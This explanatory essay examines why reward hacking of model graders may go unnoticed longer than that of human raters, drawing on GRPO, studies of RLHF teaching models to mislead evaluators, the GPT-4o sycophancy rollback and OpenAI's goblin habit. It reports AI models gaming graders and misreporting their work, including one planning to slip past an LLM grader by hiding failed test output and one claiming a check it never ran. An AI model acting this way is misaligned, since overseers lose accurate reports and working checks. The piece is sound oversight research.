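# Why exploitation of model graders may go unnoticed longer than exploitation of human raters

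## How AI outputs are graded in training, and what it means for an exploit to go unnoticed

In its longest round of training, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In later rounds, called post-training, it learns to answer questions, follow instructions and write in a certain manner. In much of post-training, the model writes an answer, a person or another model scores it, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*. A person whose judgement contributes to the score is a *human rater*, and a model that gives the score is a *grader*.

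Scores are only a proxy for what developers want, so a policy can pick up habits that raise its score without improving its work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and each such habit is an *exploit*. Both human raters and model graders can be exploited, but the claim examined here is that exploits of model graders tend to run longer before anyone recognises them. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how scoring works and a fairly strict definition of "unnoticed".

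### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes the usual recipe in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a raw model on good answers until it behaves like an assistant. They then build a way to score its answers. Finally, they run reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to give answers that score higher. This last stage repeats one short step many times.

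The software draws a prompt from a pool. One of Lambert's example prompts asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on the mysteries of the ancient world, each from a different culture and period. The policy writes several answers, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A grader scores each answer. The software then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the wording of higher-scoring answers more probable and that of lower-scoring ones less probable, and moves on to the next prompt.

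A widely used rule for that shift is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method needed an extra model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer one should expect. GRPO drops the extra model and compares each answer with its siblings. If the scores of all the answers to one prompt have mean μ and standard deviation σ, an answer with score r has the "advantage"

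$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. (Other terms in the full formula limit the size of each update and penalise drift from a reference model.) Suppose four museum answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.21, so their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These advantages make the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and have no direct effect on the other two.

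An answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. When every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group's scores. *RePO* (2025) proposes a variant of GRPO that aims to reduce this weakness. An exploit can spread through this comparison only while some answers in a group use it and others don't. Once every answer uses it, the comparison neither rewards nor discourages it, so the exploit remains.

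### Who or what gives the score

Having people score every answer would be impractical. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass through the set would require more than nine million scores. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent.

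Three arrangements are common, and they differ in how much people still see.

**People keep rating fresh outputs.** At intervals during training, raters read pairs of answers from the current version of the policy and say which is better. Their choices go into a *reward model*, a model that learns to turn any answer into a single number. The usual method fits the numbers so that the difference between two answers predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

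$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point higher, then people choose it about 73% of the time. The reward model scores outputs during training, and each new batch of human ratings corrects it.

**A reward model is trained once and then scores all later outputs.** In this setup, the human raters finish before reinforcement learning starts. The reward model learns from an earlier model's answers, and the policy's answers gradually become less like them. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. To address this, the paper also tests retraining the reward model on the policy's newest outputs, with 10% older data mixed in.

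**An LLM judge scores an answer against a rubric or a reference answer.** The judge is a language model that receives these along with the prompt and grading instructions. Lambert reprints a ten-point rubric for the museum question. Some points are close to mechanical, such as whether the answer names exactly five artefacts. Others are matters of taste, such as whether it conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which is nonetheless labelled a hard rule. Quite often a model writes the rubric too. Lambert gives the example of an instruction that asks a model to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each science question. In that case, people write only the instructions for producing the criteria and the scores.

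Training from human feedback also involves machine grading. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Constitutional AI* that even in this kind of training, the signal comes from a preference model (their term for a reward model) and not from a person looking at the output. Their own method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, used a language model instead of people to judge harmlessness. The language model compared pairs of answers against roughly ten written principles, and the team trained a preference model on those choices together with human labels for helpfulness. They warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly observed. Commercial developers also mix signals. OpenAI, for example, says it updates the models in ChatGPT using reinforcement learning on reward signals "from a variety of sources".

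So human and machine scoring differ only in degree, namely in how recently and how often a person has read the kind of text the policy now produces.

### What an exploit is

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

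Noise is error without a pattern, so a score may be too high on one answer and too low on the next. Bias is error that follows some feature of the answer, so answers with that feature consistently score too high. This distinction applies to both human raters and model judges. It is a simplification, since a real judge's bias may depend on how good the answer is, but it lets us define an exploit as a pattern in the outputs that raises the bias term without raising the true quality.

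Take the museum answers again. The two in the middle are equally good and both deserve 0.6. One of them, however, ends with a sentence declaring that it meets every requirement of the brief, and this judge's scores run 0.2 too high for answers that praise themselves. The four scores are now 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Under GRPO the self-praising answer gets an advantage of +0.65, and its equally good sibling gets −0.22. One empty sentence has turned two answers of the same worth into an example to imitate and an example to avoid. (The numbers are invented; self-praise is one of the biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues study.)

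Noise favours a given feature in one group and counts against it in another, so most of it cancels over thousands of groups, whereas bias pushes the same way each time. Lambert offers as a rule of thumb that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, and that data from models is low in noise and high in bias. If he is right, model graders give the policy a steadier target to exploit than human raters do. But this is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, and raters share biases too. Elsewhere in the book, Lambert traces sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user, to human failings that the instructions to raters seldom cover. Model graders can add biases of their own. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that when a model replaces the human annotators, the reward inherits that model's blind spots.

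Developers can't measure true quality directly. They watch the *proxy score*, which is the score the policy trains on. To check whether it still tracks quality, they need a *reference quality*, the best independent measure they can get, such as careful expert review. If the proxy score rises while the reference quality stays flat, an exploit is the likely reason. If both rise, an exploit may still account for part of the rise in the proxy score.

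### Onset, notice, recognition and repair

When people say a developer "caught" an exploit after a certain number of days, they can mean several things, because there are four separate moments between the exploit's start and its end.

*Onset* is the point in training when the share of the policy's outputs that use the exploit starts to grow, so a stray self-praising answer early on does not count. In an ordinary training run, nobody knows when this happened. Wang, Hao and colleagues could date it only because they had planted the bias themselves, and they still give a range of steps around their best estimate.

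*First notice* is when somebody finds something odd in the outputs. For example, an engineer remarks that the answers have become longer, or a user complains about the tone. At this stage, the change could just as well be a harmless shift in style. It is also easy to miss, since a single self-praising answer only seems a little smug at the end. The drift becomes visible when somebody compares early outputs with late ones.

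*Recognition* also requires someone to establish that the pattern raises the score without improving the answer. This is simple to test for self-praise in a closing sentence. A tester can delete the sentence, have the judge score the answer again, and see whether the score drops even though the substance is the same. For an exploit such as a plausible but false citation, recognition may take an expert an afternoon per answer.

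*Repair* is any change meant to stop the exploit, such as a corrected rubric, a new reward model or a return to an earlier version of the policy. It may come an hour or months after recognition, and it may fail.

The *detection delay* is the time from an exploit's onset to its recognition. A company that withdraws a model three days after the first complaint has responded quickly, but those three days exclude the time before the complaint, which is most of the delay for a hidden exploit. Comparing human raters with model graders is fair only if the delay is measured between the same two events for both. Lists of known cases also make delays look shorter than they are, because they include only exploits that somebody eventually recognised. Others may have disappeared by accident when developers changed the grader, and some may still be running.

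### A simple model of the delay

A little arithmetic shows which quantities matter. Suppose people read n outputs a day, a share p of the outputs contains the exploit, and a reader who meets it recognises and reports it with probability d. Each reading then leads to a report with probability p·d. On average it takes 1/(p·d) readings to get one report, and at n readings a day this gives

$$\text{expected detection delay} = \frac{1}{n \cdot p \cdot d}\ \text{days}$$

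Suppose one team uses a model to grade outputs in training. Its engineers read 20 outputs a day as an *audit*, a check outside the training signal. An exploit appears in 1% of outputs, and the engineers read carefully enough to recognise and report it half the time. They see it once every five days on average, so the expected delay before they report it is 10 days. A second team uses human raters, who score 5,000 outputs a day. They work fast and recognise the same exploit only 2% of the time, but they see it 50 times a day on average, so the expected delay is 1 day.

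These figures are illustrative, but they show how reading more outputs can compensate for being worse at recognising an exploit. The raters read 250 times as much as the engineers, so they are more likely to find the exploit unless they are more than 250 times worse at recognising it, which here means a d below 0.002. If d is zero, they never find it, no matter how many raters there are.

The expected delay is only an average. The chance that nobody has reported the exploit after t days is roughly e^(−n·p·d·t). For the team with the 10-day average, that chance is about 37% after ten days and 5% after thirty.

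The share p also rises above 1%, because reinforcement learning spreads whatever scores well. Once half of all outputs contain the exploit, engineers who recognise it half the time they see it need to read only four outputs on average to find it. An exploit that people can recognise therefore tends to be found as it spreads, provided that someone reads the outputs. For one to stay hidden after it has spread widely, d must be very small or n must be close to zero.

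There are two reasons to expect a small d among raters. Their job is to say which of two answers is better, and they may have no way to report that something is off. More important, the exploits that remain after training are ones raters tend to accept as good, because training would remove an exploit that most raters saw through and marked down. An engineer reading the outputs of a policy trained against a model grader doesn't have this second disadvantage, at least at first, because training selected the exploit for its effect on the grader, not on the engineer.

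The formula fails when readers share a *blind spot*, a kind of error that all of them systematically miss, because it treats every reading as an independent chance to notice the exploit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every rater is blind to the exploit, and that otherwise each recognises it with probability 0.04. The average d is still 0.02, so the formula still predicts detection in one day. But the 5,000-a-day team would either find the exploit in about half a day or never find it, however many outputs it read.

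### The argument in outline

Exploitation of model graders may go unnoticed longer than exploitation of human raters for four reasons. Few people read the outputs that a model grader scores. Some exploits are hard for people to recognise even when they do read the output. Developers often use another model to check outputs, and although it can read all of them, it may share the grader's blind spots. Finally, a rising score looks like progress, so developers see no reason to look harder.

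The main counter-argument, based on the filter just described, is that exploits of human raters are the best hidden, however many outputs people read. These exploits work by persuading people, and people are the ones who would have to notice them. An exploit of a model grader, by contrast, may look absurd to the first person who reads it.

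## How exploitation of human raters comes to light

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short videos of a robot attempting a task and asking which looked better. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that from the raters' angle it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's blog post announcing the research, *Learning from human preferences*, includes an animation of the false grasp.

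People who rated such videos had little information. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the post, gave their contractors one or two sentences about each task and showed them pairs of clips one to two seconds long. The contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair, which is too little time to judge depth well from a flat clip.

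The team fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made it easy for raters to estimate depth. OpenAI didn't report who first saw the trick or how far training had got by then, so we don't know how long it went unnoticed. But the exploit was easy to expose. The raters' blind spot came from the camera angle, so a second camera would have removed it. A simulator also tracks the positions of the hand and the object, so a few lines of code could have checked whether they touched.

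More ratings would not have corrected the false grasp if raters still saw the robot hand from the same angle, because they would have gone on preferring it. Fresh ratings can correct other faults in a reward model, such as one that Christiano and colleagues found in the video game Pong. They normally collected new comparisons throughout training, but in one test they gathered them all at the start and then trained the policy against the resulting reward model. A program made the choices in this test, using the game's true score, in place of people. The result was sometimes an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same volley went on forever.

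### Wrong answers that pass a timed check

The robot's raters lacked a view of the scene. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who had the evidence in front of them but not much time. They asked whether standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people it has done it.

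The study used two tasks. In question answering, the policy received a passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined the right answers. In programming, the policy wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, small checks that run a program on a given input. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

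The evaluators were fairly skilled. For question answering, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage on screen. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. Nobody told them whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

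During training, the researchers scored outputs with automatic stand-ins for human judgement rather than asking these people to score them. For question answering, they trained one policy against a reward model built from human verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they watched how evaluators checked a program. Because the evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude score correlated with human verdicts almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.59 against 0.63).

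In all three set-ups, human approval rose while correctness barely changed. The table shows how training affected the evaluators' judgement. Its last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
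| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators could choose only between two verdicts, right or wrong. Those in the first row chose incorrectly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The programming evaluators worked at least as hard after the policy was trained, spending slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the policy's errors had changed. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the policy made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

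The programs changed similarly, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made its fault easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained control policies that were rewarded only for right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less than before. Evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. The damage to human judgement therefore seems to come from training on an imperfect score rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

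### A dispute about the question-answering results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it. When they reran the published code, their policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the inputs. The code cut each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had another language model, GPT-4o, compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it rated 88.6% of the cut training stories as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story.

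With most of the story missing, the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little except persuasive wording. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the proxy score rose with it. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy score rose.

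They repeated only one of the three set-ups, the one with the general reward model, and didn't rerun the human study. On programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped answers at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Even so, they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result.

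Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software often truncates inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long text. The second point is only partly convincing, because the evaluators in their study had the story.

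The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people. But how long exploitation goes undetected depends on whether people notice persuasive wrong answers, whatever caused the model to produce them. The human study is still evidence on that question, and the programming figures are better supported than the others.

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), compared a model before and after RLHF and also found better ratings but worse content. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses got the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, Marketplace, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) all became more common, which a developer who watched only the ratings would have missed.

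### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented exploit of human raters in a commercial product is ChatGPT's flattery of its users in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, but it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

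The first signs came in March, before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

OpenAI then tested the update with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. According to the reprint in Khaleej Times, which draws on four employees, users preferred the candidate version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

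Some expert testers, however, told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found HH too eager to validate the user and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If OpenAI is right, its staff noticed something odd before release without recognising what it was, whereas if the employees are right, some staff recognised the exploit and the company released the update anyway. OpenAI says it went ahead because the users who tried the update liked it, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that management put engagement figures first.

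OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first public explanation.

On Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April, OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and its internal signals while users complained in public. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes one who wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT praised them for saying something "deep as hell". By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly.

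OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. It published its first explanation on Tuesday. On Wednesday the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the flattery a big story and said that several journalists had already contacted him about it. OpenAI published a longer account on Friday 2 May.

OpenAI was sure of the problem about three days after the rollout began. The detection delay was longer, because the flattery must have begun to spread during training, on a date OpenAI hasn't published.

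A milder form may have lasted much longer. The Decoder notes that the restored March version also had sycophancy problems, which fits the timing of the emails. If so, OpenAI caught the extreme version within days and then went back to a version with a milder form of the same exploit.

Neither the thumbs ratings nor the A/B tests revealed the problem before release. A user who enjoys a compliment clicks thumbs-up. The A/B tests counted the same clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and flattery can raise all of these. When the training signal and the test both measure whether people like a reply, they miss the same problems. The warnings came from testers and users who could describe in their own words what bothered them.

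### Why auditors may be fooled too

The flattery came to light because many people disliked it. An exploit that everyone finds convincing is harder to expose. The engineers who audit outputs are also people, and if it convinces them too, d in the detection-delay formula is close to zero for them as well.

Wen and colleagues write that developers can usually tell a model is bad by looking at a few examples, but that this check may fail when the model has learned to mislead people. They include themselves and their readers among those who could miss the problem.

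In their results for the general reward model, 48.2% of the evaluators' verdicts on the trained policy's answers were wrong. If these people audited a thousand answers at three minutes each, their verdicts would be little more accurate than guessing. Because approval rose while correctness didn't, a developer who used this kind of human review as the reference for quality would wrongly conclude that the policy had improved.

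Wen and colleagues also tried automatic detection with a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned from ordinary rewards.

The usual reply is that auditors may have more time, more expertise or more to lose than raters, so an exploit that works on a hurried rater may fail on them. The evidence for these three advantages is uneven.

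The evidence is clearest for giving people more time. People could determine the right answers to the questions that fooled Wen's evaluators because they had no time limit, and people without a deadline also wrote the unit tests that exposed the bad programs. An auditor can likewise check fewer answers and spend longer on each. Checking a thousand answers for three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is also enough time to check 50 answers for an hour each. If a tenth of the outputs contain the exploit, about five of those 50 will have it, and someone will have checked each of them against the source.

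Expertise probably helps, but the evidence is thinner. OpenAI's testers, whom it describes as experienced model designers, disliked the update that ordinary users preferred. They also had an advantage unrelated to skill, because the model had learned from users' thumbs ratings to please users, not testers. Wen's programming evaluators were experienced in Python, but the error rate still rose for nine of the ten. The study didn't compare stronger evaluators with weaker ones, so we can't tell from it how much better a professional engineer would have done.

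Having a stake in the outcome doesn't reliably help people notice exploitation. Wen's evaluators could earn up to nine dollars for a confident and correct verdict on a program, and they still made more mistakes. The people who emailed Altman in March had let ChatGPT into their private lives, yet they expressed wonder instead of alarm. A stake helps most when people see a result that good writing can't change. A programmer finds out that code is faulty when it crashes, however well the model explained it, but a person who receives false praise for a business plan may not find out for a year.

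### Which exploits surface quickly

People notice heavy flattery quickly. They can tell that a reply is gushing without knowing the right answer, and regular users can remember how the chatbot sounded last week. The exploit also looks much the same in every conversation, so when people post examples, others recognise them from their own chats. Half a billion weekly users can easily produce enough complaints to expose it over a weekend, even if most enjoy the praise. Mild flattery lacks these signs. One extra compliment looks like good manners, and the people it affects most may be the least likely to complain.

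The false grasp falls somewhere in between. It can fool every rater who sees it from only one angle, for as long as training lasts, but one look from the side is enough to recognise it. How soon people discover an exploit like this depends on whether someone thinks to show them another view.

Plausible wrong answers are the hardest to catch. Each one is wrong in its own way, so readers have no repeated phrase to notice and must check each answer against a source or a full set of tests. Someone who finds a single error in daily use will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since language models make plenty of those even when they aren't exploiting raters. Wen and colleagues could recognise the exploit because they knew the right answer to every question and could compare correctness with approval before and after training.

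## How few graded outputs people read

People noticed ChatGPT's flattery because so many of them were reading its replies. The public doesn't read the outputs of a policy still in training. Human raters read the newest outputs if they score them, but when a developer uses a model grader instead, nothing in the training software requires anyone to read them.

Bai and colleagues had this loss in mind when they warned that developers might release systems that people have not thoroughly observed, with failure modes that nobody foresaw. They also saw a benefit, since developers might no longer need "an army of human red teamers" to do the unpleasant work of trying to trick a model into writing something harmful.

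They also argued that people could oversee a model better by reading less. Training from human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to feasibly work out their combined effect, whereas anyone can read and dispute a short list of written principles. This helps when the principles themselves are at fault. But an exploit usually comes from a gap between the principles and what the grader actually rewards, and people have to look at outputs and scores to find it.

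### What one reader can cover

A small academic training run might have 300 steps with 256 graded outputs in each, or 76,800 outputs in total. Someone who reads 50 a day would need 1,536 days, a little over four years, to read them all. If the run takes two days, this person reads 100 outputs before it ends, about 0.13% of the total. A single pass through DeepSeek's question set produces about nine million outputs, which would take the same reader about 500 years.

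These shares look hopeless, but they are not the best guide to whether someone will come across an exploit. As in an opinion poll, the size of a random sample matters far more than the share of the population it covers. If an exploit appears in a share p of outputs, the chance that a random sample of m outputs contains it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

A person who reads 100 outputs has a 63% chance of seeing an exploit at least once if it occurs in 1% of outputs, and an almost 100% chance if it occurs in 10%. The chance is less than 10% if the exploit occurs in 0.1% of outputs. Two days of reading would therefore be a reasonable check on the small run once an exploit had spread, provided the reader recognised it.

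Exploits are harder to find by sampling outputs from large runs because these runs mix many kinds of task. Developers build a separate training environment for each kind, with its own prompts, tools and scoring. Suppose a run has 2,000 environments of equal size and the policy has learned to cheat in every episode of one of them. The exploit is then in only 0.05% of all outputs, and someone reading at random would need to read 2,000 on average to see it once.

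Fifty outputs a day is also a high estimate when the policy works as an agent, because one output can include many actions. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its published report on how it tested the model, describes a case that automated monitoring found during internal use, outside training. An LLM grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the model's transcript and sent the model back to work if tests seemed to be failing. The model planned to get past the grader by no longer writing the word "failed" and by producing enough clean test results to push the earlier failures out of those 400 kilobytes. That much plain text is roughly 65,000 words, which would take a person more than four hours to read.

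### What laboratories review

Developers look at what happens in training. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 included a section reviewing the models' behaviour during reinforcement learning, and two of its 2026 cards give figures for how much the company reviewed and describe how it did so.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated each summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. Several researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

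For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, drawn from thousands of environments. Tools running on Opus 4.8 wrote the summaries. Various Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. Anthropic's staff also reviewed summaries and underlying transcripts, but the company doesn't say how many.

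The 400 transcripts are about one in 3,750 of the episodes. There were thousands of environments, so most of them can't have contributed a transcript. Our reader, at 50 outputs a day, would need 82 years to read all 1.5 million episodes, which helps explain why Anthropic used models.

The models found things that a person sampling at random would probably have missed. In about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what would please a grader rather than what the task was meant to achieve. In some of these episodes, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Someone reading 50 episodes a day would take 20 days on average to find the first case, and would need 60 days for a 95% chance of finding one. A sample of 300,000 transcripts contains about 300 such cases. That count covers only reasoning the model wrote down. When Anthropic analysed the model's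 internal activity, it found signs of similar reasoning that never appeared in the text.

The Opus 5 review also found small discrepancies. When asked how likely a code base was to compile, the model repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explanation. In a puzzle about folding a cube, it guessed the answer because the problem looked familiar, then told the user that it had checked how the diagonals met. Anthropic doesn't say whether these examples came from the summaries or from the transcripts that models read in full. This matters because a summary could easily leave out a change from 0.85 to 0.82.

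Anthropic has continued this kind of work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) lists monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts among the sources the company uses to judge its newest models.

So people at a large laboratory may read very few graded outputs directly, while models read a great many. The published figures come mostly from one company and describe a search for worrying behaviour of any kind. Such a search could overlook a habit that scores well but looks harmless.

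### The goblins

That is roughly what happened at OpenAI, although the company hasn't published what its training reviews covered at the time. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers and asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, though the habit may have started earlier. OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming.

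A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. OpenAI looked again and found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", a personality setting in ChatGPT. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy reply had about 78 times as many of these mentions as a non-Nerdy reply.

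The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Under a rule such as GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, a preference like this repeatedly pushes the policy towards mentioning creatures.

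This did not explain the goblins in ordinary replies, because OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions. Yet OpenAI found that mentions rose over training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. It thinks the reward favoured playful outputs, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model learned to mention them more often. It believes the habit then grew because model-written outputs were used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

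OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning these creatures.

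Mentioning goblins did no great harm, but it fits the definition of an exploit, since the word raised the score without making the answer better. It isn't known when the habit began. Users and a staff member who had been using the product noticed it by November 2025. Recognizing it as an exploit took about four more months, because someone had to connect the word with a particular reward. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone catching the habit by reading outputs during training, and it points out that no drop in a test score or jump in a training metric revealed it.

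The episode also shows why having many readers may not be enough. ChatGPT's users must have seen a great many mentions of goblins before OpenAI understood the problem. Someone who sees one mention in an answer about bicycle repair has no reason to report it, so the chance of recognition per reading, d, was tiny. OpenAI made progress by counting the word across many replies, then comparing the scores of outputs with and without it.

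The goblins are weak evidence for the claim about graders, however. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a model. Even if it did, a reward model could have learned the preference from the human choices it was trained on, since people asked to pick the more playful answer might well pick the one with the goblin. OpenAI's account supports a narrower point, that a reward can keep reinforcing an empty habit through several releases when nobody compares outputs with their scores.

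### A reward path that nobody checked

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that some graders used in training several models had seen the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which the graders were not supposed to score. This was an error in the training pipeline, not an exploit, but it shows how long a problem with rewards can last when nobody reads what the graders receive.

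Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that an error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes and affected Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered its own error after building a system to scan past training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

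Redwood Research estimates that someone could probably have caught Anthropic's error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of examples are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance is 78%. But Redwood Research adds that the reader must know the reasoning isn't supposed to be there. To anyone else, a grader's input that includes reasoning looks normal. Reading the policy's answers wouldn't have helped, because the error was in what the graders saw.

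An earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes. A sample of 100 episodes would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected one.

### Raters read, but they answer one question

If human raters had scored the outputs instead, somebody would have read them. That doesn't mean anybody would have heard about the oddities.

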